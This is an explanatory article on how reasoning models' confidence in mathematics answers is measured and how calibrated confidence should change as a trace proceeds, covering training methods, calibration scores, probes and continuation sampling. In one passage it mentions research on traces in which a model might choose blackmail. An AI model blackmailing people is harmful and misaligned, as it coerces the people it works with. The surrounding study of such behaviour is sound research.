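# How the confidence of reasoning models changes while they work on mathematics problems

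## Reasoning models, settled answers and the measurement of calibration

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out long working before it gives an answer. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. On a competition mathematics problem, the working can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and changes of method. Researchers call the full working from one attempt a trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's current reasoning models as able to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond.

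Anyone with access to a trace can measure the model's confidence, at the end or partway through, and compare it with whether the answer is correct. The simplest way is to ask the model for a percentage. Mathematics suits the comparison because a program can check the final answer. Developers seldom publish such comparisons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no measure of calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often work with smaller models that they can run themselves.

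### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. Developers collect problems with worked solutions and adjust the model so that each solution becomes more probable, token by token. If the solution consists of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, training maximises

log P(t₁ | problem) + log P(t₂ | problem, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | problem, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

This sum counts every token of the working and gives the answer no special weight. A different but equally valid route to the same answer receives no credit.

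In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a trace and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known one. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The training algorithm then makes rewarded attempts more likely. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RLVR as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to mimic an expert's trace.

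The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They asked a base model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following the format. They did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew steadily longer, though the reward did not depend on length. Most models are trained with a mix of methods. DeepSeek-R1, the successor, went through rounds of both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,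 and Guo, Yang and colleagues then used its reasoning to train several smaller models.

The binary reward gives a lucky guess the same 1 as a careful derivation, and "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages overconfident guessing. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, has further effects on confidence, which a later section describes.

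### How a solver can be 60% sure of a settled answer

The remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13 is 9, and it was 9 before anybody worked it out. Whether a given answer is correct therefore doesn't depend on chance, so it is not obvious what a model's reported confidence of 60% in its answer could mean.

Damani and colleagues' Theorem 1, which concerns a reward for accurate confidence reports, treats the success of each answer as a biased coin flip with some probability p. They concede in a footnote that once the model has given its answer, the result of the marking is fully determined, so the objective probability of success is either 0 or 1. They add that a predictor with limited information or computation may still be uncertain.

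*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about empirical facts from uncertainty about logical ones. Suppose a computer is about to send a signal down a wire. You may be unsure what the signal will be because it depends on a coin toss you did not see, and no amount of thought will resolve that. Or you may know exactly what program the computer runs, such as one that determines whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, but not have done the calculation. In that case you can resolve the uncertainty by thinking, without any new observation.

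Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the digits of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that statement follows logically from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever it follows from, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to work by Good in 1950. The same argument applies to the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ and to every problem on a mathematics benchmark. Intermediate confidence in a mathematical answer makes sense only for solvers who have not finished the calculation or cannot be certain that they did it correctly.

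Such solvers can still choose their confidence well or badly. Somebody with no shortcut to the distant digits of π should assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7, since about a tenth of such claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues list this habit, along with calibration, among the marks of good reasoning under logical uncertainty. Similarly, a solver who got 9 by a hasty calculation, and whose hasty calculations of this kind are right six times in ten, can sensibly report 60% confidence that 9 will be marked correct. The figure describes how often the solver is right in situations that it cannot tell apart from the present one. More work may let it tell them apart, and then the figure should change, as a later section explains.

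Statisticians would call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it reflects a lack of knowledge and can shrink. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention more training data and better document retrieval as ways to reduce it. In mathematics, more computation also reduces it. But the model draws its tokens at random, so two attempts at the same problem can end in different answers. Chance therefore partly determines whether the model will solve a problem, but not whether an answer it has already given is correct.

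### Calibration relative to a set of problems

If a 60% report describes a frequency, one answer cannot show whether the report was a good one. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the usual illustration from weather forecasting: of the days on which the forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out rainy. Formally, confidence is calibrated on a collection of cases when

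P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p that the model reports.

The probability on the left is a frequency over the collection. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution" from which the cases come.

The same model can appear well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident depending on which problems are counted. Suppose a model answers 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and reports 70% confidence in every answer. It gets 47 of the easy problems and 23 of the hard ones right, for a total of 70 out of 100, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. On the hard problems it is right only 46% of the time, so its confidence is 24 points too high. On the easy problems it is right 94% of the time, so its confidence is 24 points too low.

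Real models show a very similar pattern. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for numerical confidence on six sets of questions. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on harder material, such as logic questions from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science trivia and reading comprehension. In one set, the researchers could control the difficulty exactly. The models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was close, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. When "close" meant within a year of the truth, average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%.

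None of the six sets is a mathematics benchmark, but the likely explanation depends little on their subjects. As problems get harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does, which would make a model underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones. Good calibration on school arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on olympiad problems.

### Three scores on ten answers

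Researchers usually summarise the relation between confidence and correctness with one or more of three numbers. They can calculate all three using only the confidence in each answer and whether it was correct. Here are ten invented answers, six of them correct.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
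| 4 | 0.90 | no | 0.8100 |
| 5 | 0.85 | yes | 0.0225 |
| 6 | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 |
| 7 | 0.70 | no | 0.4900 |
| 8 | 0.65 | no | 0.4225 |
| 9 | 0.55 | yes | 0.2025 |
| 10 | 0.45 | no | 0.2025 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after one has sorted the answers into bins by confidence. With N answers in all, and nₘ answers in bin m with accuracy aₘ and average confidence cₘ,

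ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |aₘ − cₘ|.

With five bins, each 0.2 wide, the top bin holds answers 1 to 5, which have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.12. The next bin holds answers 6 to 8, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.33, a gap of 0.37. The third holds answers 9 and 10, with an average confidence and accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.17.

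The result depends heavily on the choice of bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, each including its upper edge, the same ten answers have an ECE of 0.34, double the earlier figure. If answers on an edge are instead placed in the bin above, the ECE is 0.29. Larger samples reduce this problem but do not remove it. Pavlovic notes that using few bins hides errors that cancel within a bin, while using many leaves too few answers in each bin to estimate its accuracy.

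The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The last column of the table adds up to 2.22, so the Brier score is 0.222. Lower scores are better. If a group of answers has accuracy a and each answer is given confidence p, their average squared error is a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p², which rearranges to (p − a)² + a(1 − a). Only (p − a)² depends on the reported confidence, and it is zero when p equals a. The best possible score for the group therefore comes from reporting a confidence equal to its accuracy, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

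AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones:

AUROC = P(a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one),

with ties counting one half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer, bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. Answers 1 to 3 each beat all four incorrect ones, answers 5 and 6 beat three each, and answer 9 beats one. That is 19 wins out of 24, or 0.79, where 0.5 would be a coin flip and 1 a perfect ranking.

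Two imaginary models give the same ten answers as before, but with different confidences. One reports 0.60, its average accuracy, for every answer. The other reports 0.99 for each correct answer and 0.95 for each incorrect one.

| Confidence reports | ECE (five bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.17 | 0.222 | 0.79 |
| Always 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if incorrect | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1.00 |

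The constant report has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. Anyone who noticed the pattern in the model that reports 0.99 and 0.95 could pick out every mistake, even though its ECE is very poor. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC together with ECE and the Brier score.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it does not depend on the actual confidence values. Those values matter when a system must act on a fixed threshold, such as sending any answer below 80% to a human. But bad values are easier to fix than a poor ranking. Given some marked answers, one can learn a rule that maps 0.99 and 0.95 to better numbers, and AUROC stays the same if the rule preserves their order. Rescaling cannot produce a ranking if a model always reports 0.60, because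 every answer still gets the same confidence.

### Why a more accurate model can look better calibrated

ECE is also hard to interpret when researchers compare two models, or one model before and after training, because it can change with accuracy alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work through the simplest case in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a, then ECE = |a − q|. A model that always reports 0.95 has an ECE of 0.35 if it gets 60% of the answers right. If it gets 85% right, the ECE falls to 0.10 and the Brier score falls from about 0.36 to 0.14, although the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

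Yang and colleagues found this pattern in 40 comparisons between pairs of models, where differences in accuracy correlated with differences in ECE at −0.67. They then compared models in ways that hold accuracy equal, for example by looking only at questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In 120 comparisons, some between small and large models and some between the same model with and without extended reasoning, at least one of their three controls reversed the original ECE ranking 72% of the time. Counting a reversal under any one of the three controls raises that figure, and one of the controls changes which answers the models judge. Even so, a raw difference in ECE between models of unequal accuracy is weak evidence about their confidence.

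The controls can mislead as well. One of them reweights the stronger model's answers, counting its mistakes more heavily until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. For example, the stronger model might always report a confidence of 0.80 and be right 80% of the time, while the weaker one always reports 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated on the original questions. After reweighting, the stronger model's accuracy is 60% but its reported confidence is still 0.80, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 even though its answers and confidence haven't changed. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it compares correct answers with incorrect ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

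Results from Damani and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems, and asked it for numerical confidence before and after. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, so calibration improved by that measure. But if the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was equal to accuracy plus ECE, and rose from about 0.95 to about 0.99. With unchanged confidence, the gain in accuracy would have lowered ECE further, to about 0.22. AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, so after training the model's confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating its correct answers from its mistakes.

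## Ways to read confidence partway through a solution

Damani and colleagues asked their model for its confidence after it had answered. To measure confidence earlier, a researcher cuts the trace at some point and uses the part before the cut, called a prefix. The cut may come at a paragraph break, at a fixed fraction of the trace, or just after an intermediate answer, which is a candidate answer that the model states before it stops reasoning. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, give each token a position between 0 and 1 so that they can compare long traces with short ones. A program that monitors a model as it works can't use such positions directly, because the length of the trace isn't known until it ends.

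In an invented example, a model is working on a counting problem whose true answer is 204. 30% of the way through its trace, it has counted 210 cases and hasn't noticed that six of them break one of the problem's conditions. Researchers have five main ways to read its confidence at this point. These can give very different numbers because they measure confidence in different events.

### Asking the model for a number

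Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model states in words or digits. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) stop the trace just after an intermediate answer and append the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then average the digits, weighting each by its probability of being the next token. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the reading is 7.1. Confidence can also be read from the generated text alone. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model chooses among ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

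Each reading takes only a few extra tokens. The researcher must be able to insert text into an unfinished trace, and the weighted average also requires token probabilities. If a commercial service hides the trace, a user can ask for the model's confidence only after the answer arrives. To find the right places to ask, Cheng and colleagues had a second language model pick out sentences that state an answer and could plausibly end the reasoning. They checked its choices by hand and found a precision of 0.89.

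If a prompt refers to "this answer", the model should report the chance that its current answer is correct. "How confident are you?" is ambiguous, because it could also refer to the chance that the model will solve the problem. *CALIBER* distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, P(correct | problem), from the chance that one finished answer is correct, P(correct | problem, trace, answer), and trains a model to report the first before it reasons and the second afterwards. Partway through a solution, either chance can be asked for, and the two can differ. A model with good reason to doubt 210, but also to expect that it will find the mistake, should report low confidence in the answer and high confidence that it will solve the problem.

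The confidence number a model gives when asked is also generated text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may reflect training patterns, the phrasing of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning, rather than a calibrated internal probability. Asking partway through also interrupts the solution. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) avoids this by asking only after the complete answer, when the question can no longer affect it. A researcher who wants an earlier number can ask on a copy of the prefix and let the original trace continue without the question, but the number still comes from a model responding to an inserted question that it might never have written itself.

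The wording of the trace also expresses confidence, as "so it must be 210" is more decisive than "maybe 210". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores the decisiveness D of each step's wording, estimates the model's internal confidence C, and measures their agreement as 1 − |D − C|. A step with D = 0.9 and C = 0.6 scores 0.7. The paper calls C a proxy that depends on the estimator, so this comparison requires first choosing another way to read confidence.

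### Forcing an early answer

One can cut the reasoning trace short and make the model answer immediately, instead of asking how sure it is. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this after every step by appending the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. This produces a series of forced answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer the model gives with no working.

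One way to measure confidence is to use the probability of a forced answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Theater*, so they could convert the model's scores for the letters A to D into four probabilities that add up to 1. They allowed the model a single token, which stops it from working further on the problem as it answers.

Mathematics problems have no such short list of options. For these, Tan and colleagues describe a method called DEER, which scores a trial answer by the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position. Suppose "210" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.85, 0.98 and 0.96. The chance of writing 210 is their product, 0.80, but the DEER score is the cube root of the product, 0.93. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens, but the score is then no longer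 the probability of the answer.

The alternative is to sample several forced answers and count how many agree. This works without token probabilities, as long as one can cut the trace and insert text. It takes more computation, because ten samples at each of eleven points add 110 short answers to a single trace. In the invented example, eight of the ten forced answers are 210, one is 204 and one is 198.

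These counts directly estimate how the model would answer if it had to stop now, and the estimate depends on the inserted text. Dynasor-CoT, one of the methods that Tan and colleagues include, has the model continue from the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", although it may not have found an answer. Researchers call inserted text off-policy when the model would not plausibly have written it at that point.

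Text inserted into a model's reasoning can have a different effect from text the model wrote. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences discouraging blackmail into traces where a model might choose it. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had almost no effect on average. Replacement sentences that the model generated at the same point had larger effects. Blackmail scenarios are very different from counting problems, but Boppana and colleagues suspect a similar difficulty with their forced answers. In the smallest model they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, forced answers predicted the final answer much less accurately than a classifier that used the model's internal activations. They attribute this to the abrupt end of the reasoning. A poor forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no better answer available.

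### Measuring how predictable the next token is

Token confidence uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, take the k most probable next tokens, with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, and define

c = −(1/k) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ).

The score c is high when the model is confident because it averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of all k candidates, not just the most likely one. If one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have very little, so their negative logarithms are large. With k = 5 and five equally likely tokens, each has probability 0.2 and c = 1.61. If one token has probability 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the most likely token contributes almost nothing, but each of the others contributes 4.61 before averaging, so c = 3.69.

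The score has a minimum of log k, about 3.0 for the k = 20 used in *TERMINATOR* (2026), and no upper limit, so it is not a probability. It works as intended only where the top k tokens hold most of the probability. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely, for example, the top five would have a probability of 0.001 each and c would be 6.91, higher than for the peaked distribution above.

A single token's score is noisy because some words are predictable from grammar or formatting alone. Fu and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of, for example, the last 2,048 tokens, and Li and colleagues do the same. The reading at the 30% mark then describes a stretch of recent text. This method requires access to the top k probabilities at each position, but no extra tokens or inserted text.

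Token confidence measures how predictable the next token is, not whether the answer is correct. A model that has wrongly arrived at 210 can copy it into the next line with very high token confidence. *TERMINATOR* lined up many traces at the point where the final answer first appears and found a spike in token confidence there. A wrong answer would plausibly show a similar spike, since the earlier working can make a wrong number just as predictable.

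Token confidence can be read without affecting a trace, but using it to stop a trace early changes the outcome. Fu and colleagues run 16 complete traces on a problem to set a threshold, then stop any later trace whose windowed confidence falls below it, so users of this system don't learn whether a stopped trace would have recovered. For their experiments, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 complete traces per problem, which an ordinary user would not have.

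### Training a probe on hidden states

For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, or activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts something about the trace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built theirs as follows:

1. They split each trace into paragraphs, and started a new chunk wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning.
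2. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and compared it with the true answer. They merged chunks without an answer into their neighbours.
3. They took the hidden state of the model's last layer at the last token of each chunk.
4. They trained a two-layer neural network to predict from it whether the chunk's answer was correct.

The result is an estimate of the probability that the current answer is correct. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues took hidden states from earlier paragraphs and labelled them by whether the next intermediate answer was correct. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the result estimated the probability that an answer the model had not yet written would be correct.

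The event whose probability a probe estimates depends on the labels used to train it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) label every point of a trace according to whether its final answer was correct, so their "confidence probe" estimates the chance that the attempt will end correct. Boppana and colleagues train their probe on the option the model eventually chose, right or wrong, so it estimates which answer the model will give. These researchers might all describe their probe's output as the model's confidence.

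A trained probe takes little compute to run and adds nothing to the trace. But it needs a large set of labelled traces and access to hidden states, which in practice means the researcher must have the model's weights. Its accuracy also depends on its design. On four-option questions, Boppana and colleagues found that a simple linear probe given the hidden state of one token at a time predicted the final choice 32% of the time, while a probe that pooled information from the whole prefix predicted it 88% of the time.

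The main worry is that a probe may detect something that only correlates with correctness. Hard problems tend to produce long traces and wrong answers, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting length. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compare their probe with a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracks. A later section covers how well probes do in such tests.

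### Letting the model finish many times

The most direct way to find out where a prefix leads is to let the model continue from it repeatedly, with new random draws each time, and check the final answers. The continuation success rate is the fraction that are correct. With K continuations and outcomes yⱼ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise,

continuation success rate = (1/K) · (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K).

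Sampling several continuations from this point estimates the chance that the attempt will end with a correct answer. The current answer affects this estimate only by influencing how the model continues. In the example, 6 of 10 continuations identify the six bad cases and end at 204.

The method needs only the ability to resume a trace and a known answer to check against, not probabilities or hidden states. However, it takes a lot of computation. Subhnil and colleagues divide traces into steps of at least 400 tokens. They run 8 continuations from the start, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that, then return to some of these points and run 16. For a 30-step trace, which has at least 12,000 tokens, the first pass alone runs 136 continuations from 17 points. At up to 4,096 tokens each, these could total about 557,000 tokens, over 40 times the length of a 12,000-token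 trace.

Even then, the estimates are rough. If the true chance is 60%, the standard deviation of a rate based on ten independent continuations is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Subhnil and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 10 points with 8 continuations and 7 points with 16 when the true rate is near 10%.

Running continuations from a point in the trace adds no outside text, so it is the least intrusive way to test what the model would do next, but the settings affect the result. Subhnil and colleagues run several continuations from each point. One always takes the most probable token and the others draw tokens at random, so the success rate is not quite the chance that a random continuation succeeds. A cap of 4,096 tokens can also cut off solutions that the model would have completed, particularly near the start of a problem, since the original traces could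 run to about 16,000 tokens. A continuation that reaches 204 by an invalid argument also counts as a success.

There is a close mathematical link between these rates and a probe trained on final correctness. Let Y be 1 if an attempt ends correct and 0 if not, let V be the true chance of success from a given prefix, and let h be the hidden states that the probe can see. Under a proper scoring rule, the ideal probe outputs the average of Y among all prefixes with the same h. The average of Y over many attempts from one prefix is V, so

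E[Y | h] = E[V | h].

The probe therefore estimates the average continuation success rate across all the prefixes it cannot distinguish, without running any continuations when in use. Subhnil and colleagues prove a version of this in which longer traces count for more because they contribute more training points. The output equals V for a particular prefix only if the hidden states contain all the information in the prefix that is relevant to success. A real probe, with limited data and an imperfect fit, may fall well short of this ideal.

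### Agreement with the final answer measures commitment

Researchers often want to know when a model made up its mind. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each trace at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length. At each of the eleven points they sample forced answers and record the fraction that match the answer the model gave at the end of the full trace. They call this fraction confidence, but it is more precise to call it commitment. With m forced answers at a given point,

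commitment = (number equal to the model's final answer) / m,

correctness = (number equal to the true answer) / m.

Commitment and correctness are identical when the final answer is correct, but they can be as far apart as 1 and 0 when it is wrong. For example, a model that immediately settles on the wrong answer 210 and never reconsiders has a commitment of 1 and a correctness of 0 throughout. Commitment alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is correct. It should also be near 1 at the end of almost any trace, because by then the model has usually written the final answer, which the forced answers are compared with.

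Gai and colleagues use both measures in the same paper. They count agreement with the true answer, rather than with the model's own final answer, in their training experiments and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A rising confidence curve can therefore mean that the model is approaching either its own final answer or the right one, depending on the part of the paper.

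Agreement can still be useful evidence of correctness, but only after someone has checked how the two are related. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues cut traces at 75% of their length and let the model finish them again. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached the same answer again 95.5% of the time when its original answer was correct and 61.7% of the time when it was wrong. These averages cover only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

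Suppose that those rates apply to a problem the model solves in 30% of its attempts. The chance that a repeated answer is correct is then

(0.3 × 0.955) / (0.3 × 0.955 + 0.7 × 0.617) ≈ 0.40.

Repetition raises the probability from 30% to 40%, and the answer is still more likely wrong than right.

A model's rating of an answer doesn't necessarily show whether it will commit to that answer. Cheng and colleagues compared the model's rating of each intermediate answer with whether it then stopped and gave that answer, and found a rank correlation of only 0.15. Even a perfect relationship would have produced only about 0.59, because so few intermediate answers were the last in their trace, but 0.15 is still low.

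### Different readings of the same prefix

Suppose the original trace in the example ended at 210, so the attempt failed. The probe in the table was trained on whether attempts end in a correct answer.

| Reading at 30% of the trace | Value | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 70% | The current answer, 210, is correct |
| Forced answers equal to 210 | 80% | The model would answer 210 if stopped now, as it later did |
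| Forced answers equal to 204 | 10% | The model would answer correctly if stopped now |
| Token confidence | Higher than at 90% of positions | The next token is predictable |
| Probe | 55% | An attempt with similar hidden states ends correct |
| Continuation success rate | 60% | This attempt, resumed from here, ends correct |

All of these measurements can be accurate. The verbalized 70% can be well calibrated even though 210 is wrong, since 30% of answers with that rating should be wrong. The forced answers show that the model would very probably answer 210 if someone stopped it. Token confidence is high because the model is in the middle of routine arithmetic. The probe's 55% is right if 55% of similar-looking attempts succeed. The continuations show that the model usually finds its mistake, although it did not in this attempt.

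If the original trace had ended with the answer 204, commitment at the 30% mark would have been 10% rather than 80%, even though the prefix and all ten forced answers would have been the same.

The differences matter to anyone who uses a reading to decide when to stop the model. A program that stops the model once verbalized confidence reaches 70%, or once 80% of forced answers agree, would most likely return 210 here. The chance of a correct answer is about 10% if the model stops at this point and about 60% if it continues.

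## How calibrated confidence should move as reasoning proceeds

The model in the counting example might be 70% confident in 210 at one point and 40% confident a page later. One such change doesn't show whether the model is calibrated, but over many cases a calibrated model's changes should follow a pattern, which depends on whether all the confidence readings are for the same answer.

### Confidence in a fixed answer

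Let X be a proposition that stays the same throughout, such as "7¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 9 on division by 13". A solver gives X the probability P(X) and is about to do more work, which will have one of several possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. After result e, the solver's probability for X will be P(X | e). The average of these later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, is

Σ P(e) · P(X | e) = Σ P(X and e) = P(X).

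The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one of the results will occur. So the solver's expected next probability equals its current one. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Suppose the solver is 60% sure that the remainder is 9 and plans to recompute it by a second method. If 9 is right, the second method will also give 9 with probability 0.9. If 9 is wrong, it will still give 9 with probability 0.15. The two methods will therefore agree with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. After agreement the solver should be 0.54/0.60 = 90% sure, and after disagreement 0.06/0.40 = 15% sure. The weighted average of these is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60, equal to the initial confidence.

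A solver who is 90% sure of an answer and then finds out for certain whether it is right should go up to 100% nine times in ten and down to 0% once in ten. Confidence rises more often than it falls, but each rise is 10 points and each fall is 90. So confidence that rises in most traces is not a fault, as long as the average change is zero.

Calibrated confidence should not rise predictably on average as reasoning proceeds. A solver who is 60% sure but expects to be 80% sure after the check already has grounds for 80% confidence and should adopt it now. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers now and averages 80% later. The number of correct answers is the same at both times. If 60 are correct, the later confidence is 20 points too high on average. If 80 are correct, the earlier confidence is 20 points too low, and if 70 are correct, both are off by 10 points.

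This frequency argument needs no assumption about how the model produces its numbers. However, calibration at each time separately is a weaker condition than the martingale property. Suppose a model gives 80% to half of its answers and 40% to the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Later it gives 60% to every answer. Both sets of readings are calibrated, since 60% of all the answers are correct, but anyone who saw an earlier reading of 80% could predict a fall of 20 points. The later readings omit information that the earlier ones contained. To rule this out, the later confidence has to be calibrated even among cases that share the same earlier confidence.

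The average must also include problems the model fails to solve. In the recomputing example, if 9 is right, the solver's expected confidence after the check is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.15 ≈ 83%. If 9 is wrong, it is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 26%. A graph that includes only problems the model eventually solved will therefore slope upward even for a perfect reasoner. Following the true answer through each trace has a similar effect, because the researcher picks that answer using an answer key the model doesn't have. For a fair test, the researcher has to pick the answer to follow using only what the model had written when the comparison began.

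"This attempt will end in a correct answer" is also a fixed event, so its true probability, which the continuation success rate estimates, is automatically a martingale. The chance of success from any prefix is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. The true rate therefore can't drift up or down on average over many traces sampled from the same prefix, however well or badly the model reasons. If measured rates do drift, the likely cause is a flaw in the measurement, such as a cap on the length of continuations.

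### Confidence in the current best answer

When researchers ask a model about "this answer" at several points in its reasoning, the answer may change from one point to the next. In the counting example, "this answer" might mean 210 at the 30% mark and 204 at the 90% mark. The two confidence readings would then be about different propositions, so the martingale property wouldn't apply to the change between them.

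Suppose a solver has narrowed a problem down to two answers, A and B, and gives each 50%. Further work is equally likely to leave it 90% or 10% sure of A. Its expected probability for A after that work is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as before. But if A falls to 10%, B rises to 90% and becomes the solver's answer, so the solver knows in advance that its confidence in its best answer will rise from 50% to 90%.

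The general rule follows in two lines. Let Pₜ(a) be the probability of answer a at time t, and let a* be the best answer at that time. The highest probability at the next step is at least as high as whatever a* then has, so

E[maxₐ Pₜ₊₁(a)] ≥ E[Pₜ₊₁(a*)] = Pₜ(a*) = maxₐ Pₜ(a).

The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. A calibrated reasoner's confidence in whichever answer currently seems best therefore either stays the same or rises, on average, as it works. It rises on average whenever further work has some chance of changing which answer seems best.

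By contrast, the solver's confidence that it will solve the problem should be 90% from the start, because its final answer will be right nine times in ten. Its confidence in its current answer rises to 90% as it works.

As calibrated confidence grows, the forecast also becomes more accurate. At 50%, the Brier score for A is 0.5² = 0.25 whatever the truth is. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and by symmetry it is the same at 10%. In general, a calibrated probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The expected improvement from further work is the variance of the later probability, so reasoning that never moves the probability brings no expected improvement. Here the variance is 0.4² = 0.16, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.09.

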